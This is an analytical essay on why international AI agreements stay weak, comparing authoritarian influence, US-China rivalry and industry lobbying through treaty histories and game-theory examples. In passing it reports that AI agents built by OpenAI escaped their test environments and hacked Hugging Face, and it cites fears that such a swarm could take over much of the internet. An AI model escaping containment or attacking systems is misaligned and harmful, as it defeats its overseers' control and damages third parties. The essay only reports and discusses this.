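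ITU standards are voluntary, but a government without its own experts may copy them into its laws or purchasing rules. WTO rules also require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Suppose a city wants cameras that can search a crowd for a face, and it accepts only equipment that meets the ITU standard. A company that wrote the standard around its own product qualifies at once, while competitors have to adapt theirs. If the standard covers how to store and match faces but doesn't limit when police may search, the city can install the system and call it internationally approved.

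The Chinese government encourages this work. According to Daugirdas, China passed laws in 2018 to bring more companies into standards bodies, and by 2021 it held more than 30% of the leadership posts in the ITU's technical committees. The 30% figure comes from a newspaper opinion article, and a committee chair can't adopt a standard alone.

The government's motives are also hard to separate from the companies'. The state controls China Telecom, but a camera maker would want a favourable standard under any form of government, and Western firms write standards to suit their products too. It is unclear whether the proposals displaced any stricter standard.

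### Russia and the UN cybercrime convention

Russia's campaign for a UN treaty on cybercrime is much better documented. The main existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Russia helped prepare it but never signed, complaining that a clause on access to data across borders threatened national sovereignty. An analysis in the online journal Just Security gives a different reason: Russia wanted governments to control the information that reaches their citizens, and most of the convention's members did not.

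Russia lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN treaty in 2010, then circulated a draft in 2017. In November 2019, UN members backed a Russian resolution by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. China, Iran and Venezuela supported it, while the United States and other Western countries opposed it. Negotiations began in 2022.

The 2017 draft followed the Budapest Convention closely, as Ginsburg noted, but left out the principle of proportionality, which limits how far investigators may intrude. It also proposed a UN commission to enforce the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that authoritarian governments avoid giving power to international bodies.

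| Issue | What Russia sought | What states adopted in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | No use of the word "cybercrime" | A long title with both "cybercrime" and Russia's preferred term |
| Offences | A long list, including extremism and incitement to "subversive" activities | Mostly offences from the Budapest Convention, with talks on a further protocol to follow |
| Human rights | Removal of several safeguards | The safeguards stayed |
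| Budapest Convention | A new treaty to replace it | A treaty that copies its main provisions |

The safeguards survived because the negotiating committee could put them to a vote. In August 2024 Iran asked the committee to delete several clauses, including one, based on a Canadian proposal, that says nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Iran needed a two-thirds majority but got 23 votes, with 102 against and 26 abstentions, according to India Strategic. Iran also objected to exceptions in the clauses on child abuse material. It argued in its *Explanation of Position* (2024) that the distinction between real and unreal images was artificial and that such material encourages abuse. After losing every vote, Iran let the full text pass without objection. Under the consensus rule used in the weapons talks, Iran could have held up the treaty alone.

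The 23 included Russia, India, Sudan, Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Libya. V-Dem classes all seven as autocracies, although the Economist Intelligence Unit counts India as a flawed democracy. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies that year, so at most about a quarter of them voted with Iran. Most authoritarian governments either accepted the human rights clause or did not openly oppose it.

Observers disagree about whether the treaty was a win for Russia. *The Hanoi Convention* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, called it a major win for Russia and a cover for censorship. Just Security concluded that it was not the treaty Russia wanted, because a coalition of mostly democratic states had largely determined the outcome. Russia's complaint that the text was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards", reported in Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime*, supports Just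 Security's conclusion, as does the comparison of drafts. Russia got a UN treaty and part of the title it wanted, but lost on most of the content.

The treaty could still help authoritarian governments. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) explains that it lets states request electronic evidence about any serious crime, generally one that carries a sentence of four years or more. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, its police could ask another country for a critic's messages. The other country may refuse, but is not obliged to, if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request targets someone for their political opinions. The digital rights group EFF objected that most of the investigative powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. A group of more than 160 technology firms, including Meta and Dell, warned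 that states could cooperate on "almost any criminal act they choose", according to Dawn's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups*.

Other governments share responsibility with Russia for this wide scope. Walker and Oliveira report that most governments favoured it from early on, and that Canada and New Zealand could not gather enough support for a narrower treaty. The new treaty's wording on compelling companies to hand over data comes from the Budapest Convention. Britain and Sweden both signed the new treaty on the day it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank. By April 2026, 75 countries had signed but only Qatar and Vietnam had ratified, VietnamPlus reported in *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. The treaty needs 40 parties to enter into force.

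Delegates then argued over who could observe how the treaty was carried out. The text already made a review of states' conduct optional. In January 2026 negotiators met in Vienna to write rules for the treaty's decision-making conference. According to Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, the EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted broad access for outside groups, while Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group wanted much stricter vetting. Opponents of open access also wanted limits on criticism of governments. The African Group formally rejected the chair's last compromise, and the meeting ended without any rules.

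A second article in Just Security says civil society, technology companies and academics had earlier helped make the treaty more balanced than Russia's first proposal. The two-thirds rule had protected the safeguards in New York, but delegates in Vienna sought consensus, which let the objectors keep the conference closed to outside groups for at least another year. This exclusion comes closer to obstruction than anything in the treaty itself. But authoritarian rule can't fully explain it, because the African Group includes democracies such as Ghana and South Africa.

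The deadlock also delays Russia's next aim, a protocol adding more crimes, because talks on it have to wait for the rules. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes the negotiators' next meeting, in January 2027, as another opening for Russia's plans to control information. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the proposals still under discussion include restrictions on mentioning the situation in particular countries.

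### Why China supports UN governance of AI

China fits the theory less well, because it asks for more international governance of AI while the United States refuses it. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", The Irish Times reported. At the same meeting, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

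In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He argued that a few countries and companies could otherwise monopolise AI, and that governments' approaches to governing it were too fragmented. Fu similarly told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and he criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides. He meant Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China.

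These arguments appeal to many governments for good reasons. Most countries can't build advanced models, and the UN is the only top-level body where all of them have a seat. China also has its own interest in weakening American restrictions on its access to chips.

Critics think China supports only governance that would not constrain it. Samuel King of the civil society alliance CIVICUS wrote in IPS's *AI Governance* that China's approach entirely excludes civil society from governance discussions. Daugirdas points out that China promises to respect differences in national policies, which leaves each government free to write its own rules. In a framework that requires consensus, China could block any clause on inspecting its models or on its use of AI for surveillance.

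China's absence from the September 2026 call for testing and verification of frontier AI is consistent with this view, but the United States, Britain and France were missing at its launch too. China also regulates AI extensively at home, so it doesn't object to regulation itself. As long as the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether, China can support it with little risk of being bound by it. The critics' claim will remain untested until China has to accept or reject a text that would open every country's advanced models to inspection.

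### Democracies also want exemptions and secrecy

Democratic governments ask for many of the same protections for security. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used for national security. It also lets police use live facial recognition within limits and permits emotion recognition in law enforcement and immigration control, as King notes. It does ban emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.

Ginsburg accepts part of this objection. He writes that powerful states dislike constraints whether or not they are democracies, and that democracies keep secrets too. His theory compares governments of different types but similar power. In *Legal Games*, a reply to Ginsburg, Hurd (2020) argued that democracies and authoritarian governments both use law to pursue their goals, and that those goals can differ within each group as well as between them.

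Among the leading AI powers, it is nearly impossible to separate the effects of politics from those of power. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, and any difference between them could come from their politics, their technological positions or their alliances. Trump's stated reason for refusing closer cooperation with China, "we're leading by a lot", has nothing to do with elections. It would be fairer to compare smaller states with no leading AI company to protect. Kazakhstan's signature on the September call is only slight evidence against the theory, because the call isn't binding.

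Supporters of the theory can still argue that exemptions matter more in an autocracy. If a democratic government misuses a security exemption, journalists can expose it, courts can rule against it and voters can remove it. Where a government has silenced its critics, foreign inspectors or campaign groups may be the only outside check, so the government has more reason to keep them away. If that is right, the effect of authoritarian rule should appear most clearly in disputes over who may attend meetings, what they may say and whether anyone reviews a government's conduct. Demands for security exemptions are much weaker evidence, because democracies make them too.

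## The case that state rivalry explains weak agreements

Democracies and autocracies ask for many of the same exemptions, and supporters of the state rivalry position think they do so for the same reason. Governments want their countries to lead in AI, or at least not to depend on a rival that does, and limits on AI could prevent this. On this view, governments of any kind would weaken an agreement even if no one lobbied them. Much of the theory comes from research on environmental treaties, because a state deciding whether to cut pollution also weighs a shared benefit against a burden it bears alone.

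### How one reluctant state sets the level

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program". It applies where an arrangement needs the consent of every significant party and each judges it only on its merits. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, quotes his conclusion that governments will go no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

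In an invented example, five states are negotiating how strictly developers must test AI models before release, on a scale from 0 to 100. The strictest rules they would accept are 80, 70, 60, 30 and 10. The last two states hold 80% of the world's computing power.

| How the states decide | Strictness | States covered | Computing power covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10 | All five | 100% |
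| Majority vote that binds everyone | 60 | All five | 100% |
| Coalition of the willing | 60 | Three | 20% |

Under consensus, the state at 10 decides. A majority needs three votes, and the third most willing state will go up to 60. The same three states could sign their own treaty at 60, but it would miss most of the world's computing power. Multiplying strictness by coverage gives a crude comparison of the consensus rule with the coalition's:

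10 × 100% = 10

60 × 20% = 12

The coalition's rule is six times as strict and achieves little more. It could achieve less if developers moved their work to the two states outside the coalition. The majority result is better than either, but few international bodies can bind a government that voted against a rule.

Richer states can also offer a reluctant state benefits, such as access to chips, in return for accepting a stronger agreement. But compensating the state at 10 raises the consensus only to 30, where the next state objects. To reach 60, the others would have to compensate both.

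Hovi and Sprinz think Underdal's law applies less widely than many scholars assume. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious party in European talks on pollution from power plants and could have vetoed the result. It gave way after other governments isolated it by compensating its former allies. Underdal himself later said that only states an agreement cannot do without have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect even though the United States had repudiated it. The UN's AI panel likewise went ahead over American objections because experts can write reports without American consent, but a scheme to inspect the leading American models would need that consent.

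The law does not explain why the most reluctant state stands at 10, so a weak text adopted by consensus is compatible with every explanation of AI agreements. Underdal assumed that each state cares only about its own gains and losses. But a state in a race also cares how its rival does, and may refuse a deal that would benefit both if the rival would benefit more.

### Treaties that members want to keep

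States that sign a strict treaty can still leave it, because no court or police force can make a sovereign state stay. The economist Scott Barrett built his theory on this fact. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he modelled treaties that have to last without an outside enforcer. Barrett (1998) wrote that a treaty must be individually rational, since joining is voluntary, and collectively rational, since diplomats who meet face to face can find and use any joint gain.

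In another invented case, two rival states consider a treaty that would delay new AI models for safety testing. A state loses 4 points by delaying its models. Whenever one state tests its models, both states gain 3 points each, because a dangerous model could harm either.

| What the states do | Value to a state |
|---|---|
| Both test | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 |
| Neither tests | 0 |
| Only the other state tests | 3 |
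| Only this state tests | 3 − 4 = −1 |

Both states are better off with the treaty than without it, but each would gain by cheating while the other complied. The treaty can last if each state knows that its rival will stop testing as soon as it does, because cheating then has a payoff of 0 instead of 3, while complying has a payoff of 2. Each state has to be able to see what the other is doing, so the treaty depends on verification.

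Such threats work less well in a large group. If one of a hundred members cheats, the other ninety-nine may prefer to keep cooperating without it, and the cheat knows this. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that cooperation among many countries lasts only when there is little to gain from it. Small groups can do much better, as four countries did with their treaty on fur seals in the North Pacific.

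This is fairly encouraging for AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest. A deal between them would cover most of the advanced models, and each could watch the other closely. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, recommended escaping Underdal's law in the same way, by negotiating only among the countries that matter most for climate, but in AI those countries include the most reluctant one.

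### Bargaining at home

So far each state has had a single fixed limit. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam explained where such limits come from. He argued that a negotiator plays a two-level game, bargaining both with foreign governments and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. The agreements that would win enough domestic support form what Putnam called the negotiator's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of its 100 members can block one.

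Lobbying at home can shrink a state's win-set. In the five-state example, suppose companies persuade so many legislators in the state at 60 that its negotiator can accept no more than 20. The limits become 80, 70, 30, 20 and 10, and a majority vote yields 30 instead of 60. Under consensus the result stays at 10, so the lobbying has no effect. But if all five states had been ready to accept 60, lowering one state's limit to 10 would have lowered the consensus result to 10. A consensus rule can therefore let an industry weaken a global agreement by lobbying successfully in one country.

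A narrow win-set, meaning a small range of agreements that could be ratified at home, can also help a negotiator, who can ask for concessions by arguing that the legislature would reject anything else. Governments therefore have a motive to exaggerate domestic opposition, so their own accounts of it are poor evidence of how much lobbying mattered.

### The deadlock between the United States and China

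*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments foresaw the risks of AI well enough, but that the main players' incentives make binding coordination close to impossible. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to do so through a treaty. Verification would require outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, which China cannot accept. Each country sees AI as a source of lasting advantage over the other.

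The claim about the United States goes too far. American law can restrain American developers, but only an agreement could restrain Chinese ones, and a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans. The United States therefore has some incentive to negotiate, though perhaps not enough to outweigh what it would have to give up. The claim about China also needs a qualification, because China promotes open-source models, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to checking unreleased models and how developers train them.

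Other governments add to the deadlock, according to Chatham House. Countries that depend on American or Chinese technology care more about access to it than about strict rules, and Britain has put American investment ahead of the regulation its government promised. Some barriers have little to do with rivalry. Even governments that wanted strict rules would struggle to check whether companies obeyed them. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside about €1 billion to carry out and enforce its AI Act.

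Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety. Some early evidence came in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident just as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month the United States and China agreed on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents. A hotline makes sense for two rivals that each fear an accident, and it requires neither to slow down or open its laboratories. The hack was much less serious than Chernobyl, so it is weak evidence of how states would respond to a catastrophe.

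Governments have found much to agree on outside this contest. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, analysed 327 documents on AI from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific forums, using a language model for the first round of coding and checking the quotations by hand. All four groups had the same ten priorities, including education, work and climate policy, but pursued them by different means. The United States and China belong to two of the four groups, so rivalry has not stopped all cooperation between them. But sharing priorities doesn't require a government to delay a model or admit an inspector, which are the kinds of commitments that rivalry should make difficult.

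### The American government's stated reasons

Trump explained his administration's refusal at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, saying that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The Irish Times quoted him giving the same reason that week for refusing closer cooperation with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

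His science adviser puts more weight on the dangers of bureaucracy. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told governments in New Delhi that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He compared AI to nuclear power, a source of abundance that he thinks the world left unused for decades out of fear. He argues that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries, and that controls introduced for safety make tyranny more likely. He accepts regulation but wants each country to write its own, sector by sector. He repeated the argument at the Security Council in September, saying that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

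American diplomats also object to the UN's role. In February 2026, before voting against appointing the AI panel's members, the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She added that technologies like AI would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

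Trump's argument from American leadership in AI is the closest to the rivalry theory, but it supports less than he concludes from it. A limit that slowed both countries equally would keep the United States ahead, so China would have more reason to object than the United States would. The American lead is a better reason to refuse inspections, because they could reveal American methods to a competitor. Without inspections, a limit would be hard to trust.

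Kratsios's worry about established companies resembles Stigler's, and he might well be right about a heavy licensing scheme. But national rules cannot cover a model trained abroad, and common testing standards would not need a global regulator. The complaint about the UN's mandate is the weakest of the three. Neither body makes rules, so the complaint makes sense mainly as a fear of what might follow.

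The US administration opposes global AI standards but is open to some international cooperation. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the United States signed the voluntary declaration at the New Delhi summit, having declined to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. The White House still planned to shape global norms mainly by staying ahead in AI.

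### Telling rivalry apart from lobbying

These statements don't rule out corporate influence, because the American government and American companies usually want similar things. In September 2026, US officials pressed G20 ministers to avoid new rules on AI. Their goals largely matched the thinking of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). A government would have made that request whether it was determined to beat China or had been captured by its technology industry.

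If companies wanted a rule that the government thought was bad for the country's position, a government captured by the companies would accept it, while a government driven by rivalry would refuse.

The Security Council meeting of 23 September came close to such a test. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for international safeguards. Kratsios, speaking for the US government, rejected any new global structure at the same meeting, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The government rejected international rules that two of the most important American AI companies had publicly requested, which is better evidence for the rivalry position than anything it has said about its motives.

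The evidence is still far from conclusive. It covers only two companies, and chip makers, cloud companies and investors may have told the White House something else. Executives can also support rules in general but oppose each specific text, as Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest. Process tracing of a specific clause would be a stronger test.

Even a government that ignores every lobbyist may take its idea of the national interest from companies. In New Delhi, Kratsios illustrated America's lead with the stock-market value of its AI and chip companies and the nearly $700 billion that the four largest AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. By that measure, a rule that lowers these companies' value weakens the country. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices" companies make,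 not something they are trapped in, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If he is right, companies helped create the rivalry that governments now give as a reason for refusing limits.

Chip exports could help separate commercial interest from state rivalry, because a chip maker profits from selling to its country's rival, while the government may be worse off. Kratsios listed the repeal of an earlier system of export limits among Trump's achievements, but he was speaking of sales to partners such as India, which help American companies and, in his account, American leadership. Restrictions on sales to China would be better evidence, especially if a president imposed or lifted them against the advice of his own security officials.

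Rivalry alone cannot explain why the United States was much less willing to discuss AI at the UN in 2026 than in 2024. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI in 2024, according to The Korea Times. The United States was already competing with China at the time and already had the leading companies. Rivalry may explain why the United States placed few binding limits on developers throughout this period, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI also placed few, according to Chatham House.

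Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. If the main American companies endorse a specific text and the White House still refuses it, the case that rivalry explains weak agreements will be much stronger. If the White House accepts the text after the companies endorse it, lobbying will look like the better explanation.

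## The case for industry's part in making the rules

The executives who asked the Security Council for common testing standards may have been sincere. If so, companies' influence could make an agreement stronger or better designed. People who reject the charge of regulatory capture tend to make one of two arguments, often from opposing camps. AI developers and some scholars say that officials need knowledge only companies have. Many investors, and some of President Trump's advisers, say that strict safety rules are the most likely result of capture, because large firms can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

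### Lobbying as help for busy officials

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying is a way to buy votes or change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that legislators have more goals than time, and that lobbyists help their allies get more done by giving them free research, draft wording and news about what other offices plan.

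Suppose a legislator's staff have 100 hours a month and need 20 hours to prepare a provision on any subject. The legislator cares about both AI safety and AI exports, and the staff prepare three safety provisions and two export provisions. A company's lobbyist then offers research that halves the work on exports:

Before: 20 × safety provisions + 20 × export provisions = 100 hours

After: 20 × safety provisions + 10 × export provisions = 100 hours

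If the staff still spend 40 hours on exports, they can now prepare four export provisions instead of two. If two are enough, they can use the 20 hours saved to prepare a fourth safety provision. In either case, the lobbyist has not changed anyone's mind.

On this theory, frequent meetings between officials and companies are not evidence of corruption, and they can help causes the company doesn't care about. But when the help comes from a single industry, it determines which of an official's many goals are achieved. The effect should be larger in international talks, where one diplomat may cover every digital subject for a small country. Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that companies know far more about AI than the governments and international bodies meant to keep them in check, and he wanted the companies to help close that gap.

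### Who brings evidence on AI rules

If companies' main contribution is knowledge, their written submissions to regulators should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 public comments about AI responding to 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They left out very short comments and mass campaigns, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and adjusted for comment length.

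| Who commented | Sources cited in a comment of average length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The figure for businesses understates the evidence that industry as a whole supplies, because some of it comes through trade associations, which cited laws and court cases about three times as often as their members did.

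Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as an earlier study of public health comments had found, but they found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that businesses most often refer to their own research, which contradicts the paper's own figures. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research articles they cited, compared with 16% for businesses.

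The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information in public comments. It also describes industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" as a potential delay tactic, but counting citations can't establish that. A developer that reports an unpublished test result without citing anything may give the regulator more information than a university that cites twenty references, though the regulator can't check the result. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues summarise found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so companies may not need to document their claims as thoroughly as others do.

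### What developers know and governments don't

The best evidence for the knowledge argument comes from rules that technology overtook. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many rules defined the most advanced models by thresholds that lawmakers set before "reasoning" models appeared. Those models gained much of their ability in a later stage of training, so the thresholds would have missed them. Ball also lists safety tasks that only a developer can take the main responsibility for, such as checking training data for security flaws and watching for illicit requests.

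Companies also learn from being attacked. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A diplomat drafting a rule on model safeguards would want to know that some safeguards hinder defenders.

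However, governments can obtain this knowledge without letting companies shape the rules, by requiring reports or placing inspectors in laboratories. Governments also have knowledge of their own. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, lists classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the things no private company can replicate. Companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weak reason to let them decide how strict the rules should be.

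### When strict rules suit the largest firms

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion a year, and half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. If several start-ups close and their customers bring the large firm an extra $50 million a year in profit, the law leaves that firm $30 million a year better off.

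A large firm can't easily ask for such a law in its own interest, but campaigners may ask for it on better grounds. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South had moral reasons for wanting the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists supplied an argument that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians. The two groups never needed to meet.

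Yandle thought the self-interested side often gets its way in the details of a rule. American rules of the late 1970s in effect required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to a cleaner fuel. Requiring scrubbers instead of low emissions suited the coal producers.

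The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a month after Altman had suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license powerful models. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and the heads of large AI companies as bootleggers who hope for a government-protected cartel. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

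Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer as far as start-ups are concerned. A threshold based on a model's computing power would protect them less. Ball points out that today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary, so such a rule would come to cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Ball therefore prefers to regulate large companies rather than particular models.

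An earlier California bill, SB 1047, does not fit the bootlegger theory well. It would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. If Andreessen's account were right, the largest developers should have welcomed the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it in 2024, as did Andreessen's own firm. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and Elon Musk, who owned a smaller AI company, backed it. The governor vetoed it. Large firms might still want a different strict rule, such as a federal licence.

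The model can also be applied to those who use it. Investors in start-ups gain from weak rules, and people who sincerely believe in open technology or small government give them a respectable argument. The model does not establish whether a rule is good, since the Sunday ban may have made drinkers healthier regardless of who profited from it.

### Who pays the safety advocates

Andreessen added that some of the Baptists were really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to attack AI. The most detailed version of this complaint concerns Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has spent hundreds of millions of dollars to reduce risks from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a fellowship programme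 that paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Hall and Deardorff's theory describes this well, because the fellows give free labour to busy legislators. Critics told Politico that the programme drew attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and towards speculative disasters and licensing rules that would favour leading companies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. He has since moved shares from that investment into a nonprofit vehicle, which weakens the claim that he donates for financial gain.

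Olson's theory suggests a more sympathetic reading of philanthropic funding, because a donor who pays for a whole campaign overcomes the free riding that keeps the public from organising. But the donor's priorities may differ from the public's, and voters can't remove a donor or a company's board. Philanthropic funding should face the same questions as corporate lobbying: whether the funder discloses it, what the recipients asked for, and whether the agreement's text changed as a result.

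### Safety language as a way around the law

Andreessen and Sacks both assume that companies talk about danger to get more regulation. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety measures can also help companies face less regulation.

A company can use a protective technology to place its activity outside an existing law. In federated learning, for example, a model learns from data that stays on users' own devices, so the company can argue that privacy rules on collecting data don't apply, even though it still benefits from the data. A company can also influence future law by developing the standard tests for dangerous behaviour. Regulators may then adopt those tests as the measure of safety and leave the industry in charge of them.

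Yew and Judge analyse what these technologies make possible, not how often companies use them in this way. The same test can also both protect the public and delay a law. Still, their argument helps to sort companies' proposals. The bootlegger theory predicts that large companies will ask for binding rules that rivals can't afford, whereas Yew and Judge's predicts that they will ask for voluntary standards they can write themselves. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies asked for both binding rules and voluntary standards.

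### What companies asked for in September 2026

In mid-September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

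Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the plan too, but thought companies were more likely to hold back new capabilities from the public than to slow their research.

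The bootlegger theory applies best to the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, since competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law. He also wrote that developers could gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreed limit might therefore preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. China's Global Times said the plan aimed to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to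 keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

At the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei asked for an agreement banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman called less specifically for cooperation between governments, saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Reuters reported in *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

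Delangue asked for stronger standards for disclosing incidents, recommended open-source models and warned against "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His company runs a platform for sharing open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Each executive's advice was compatible with his company's business. That doesn't prove either was insincere, but it does explain why the industry had no single position.

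### Two voluntary texts

Six days later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*. The accord has four points for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

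- Internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

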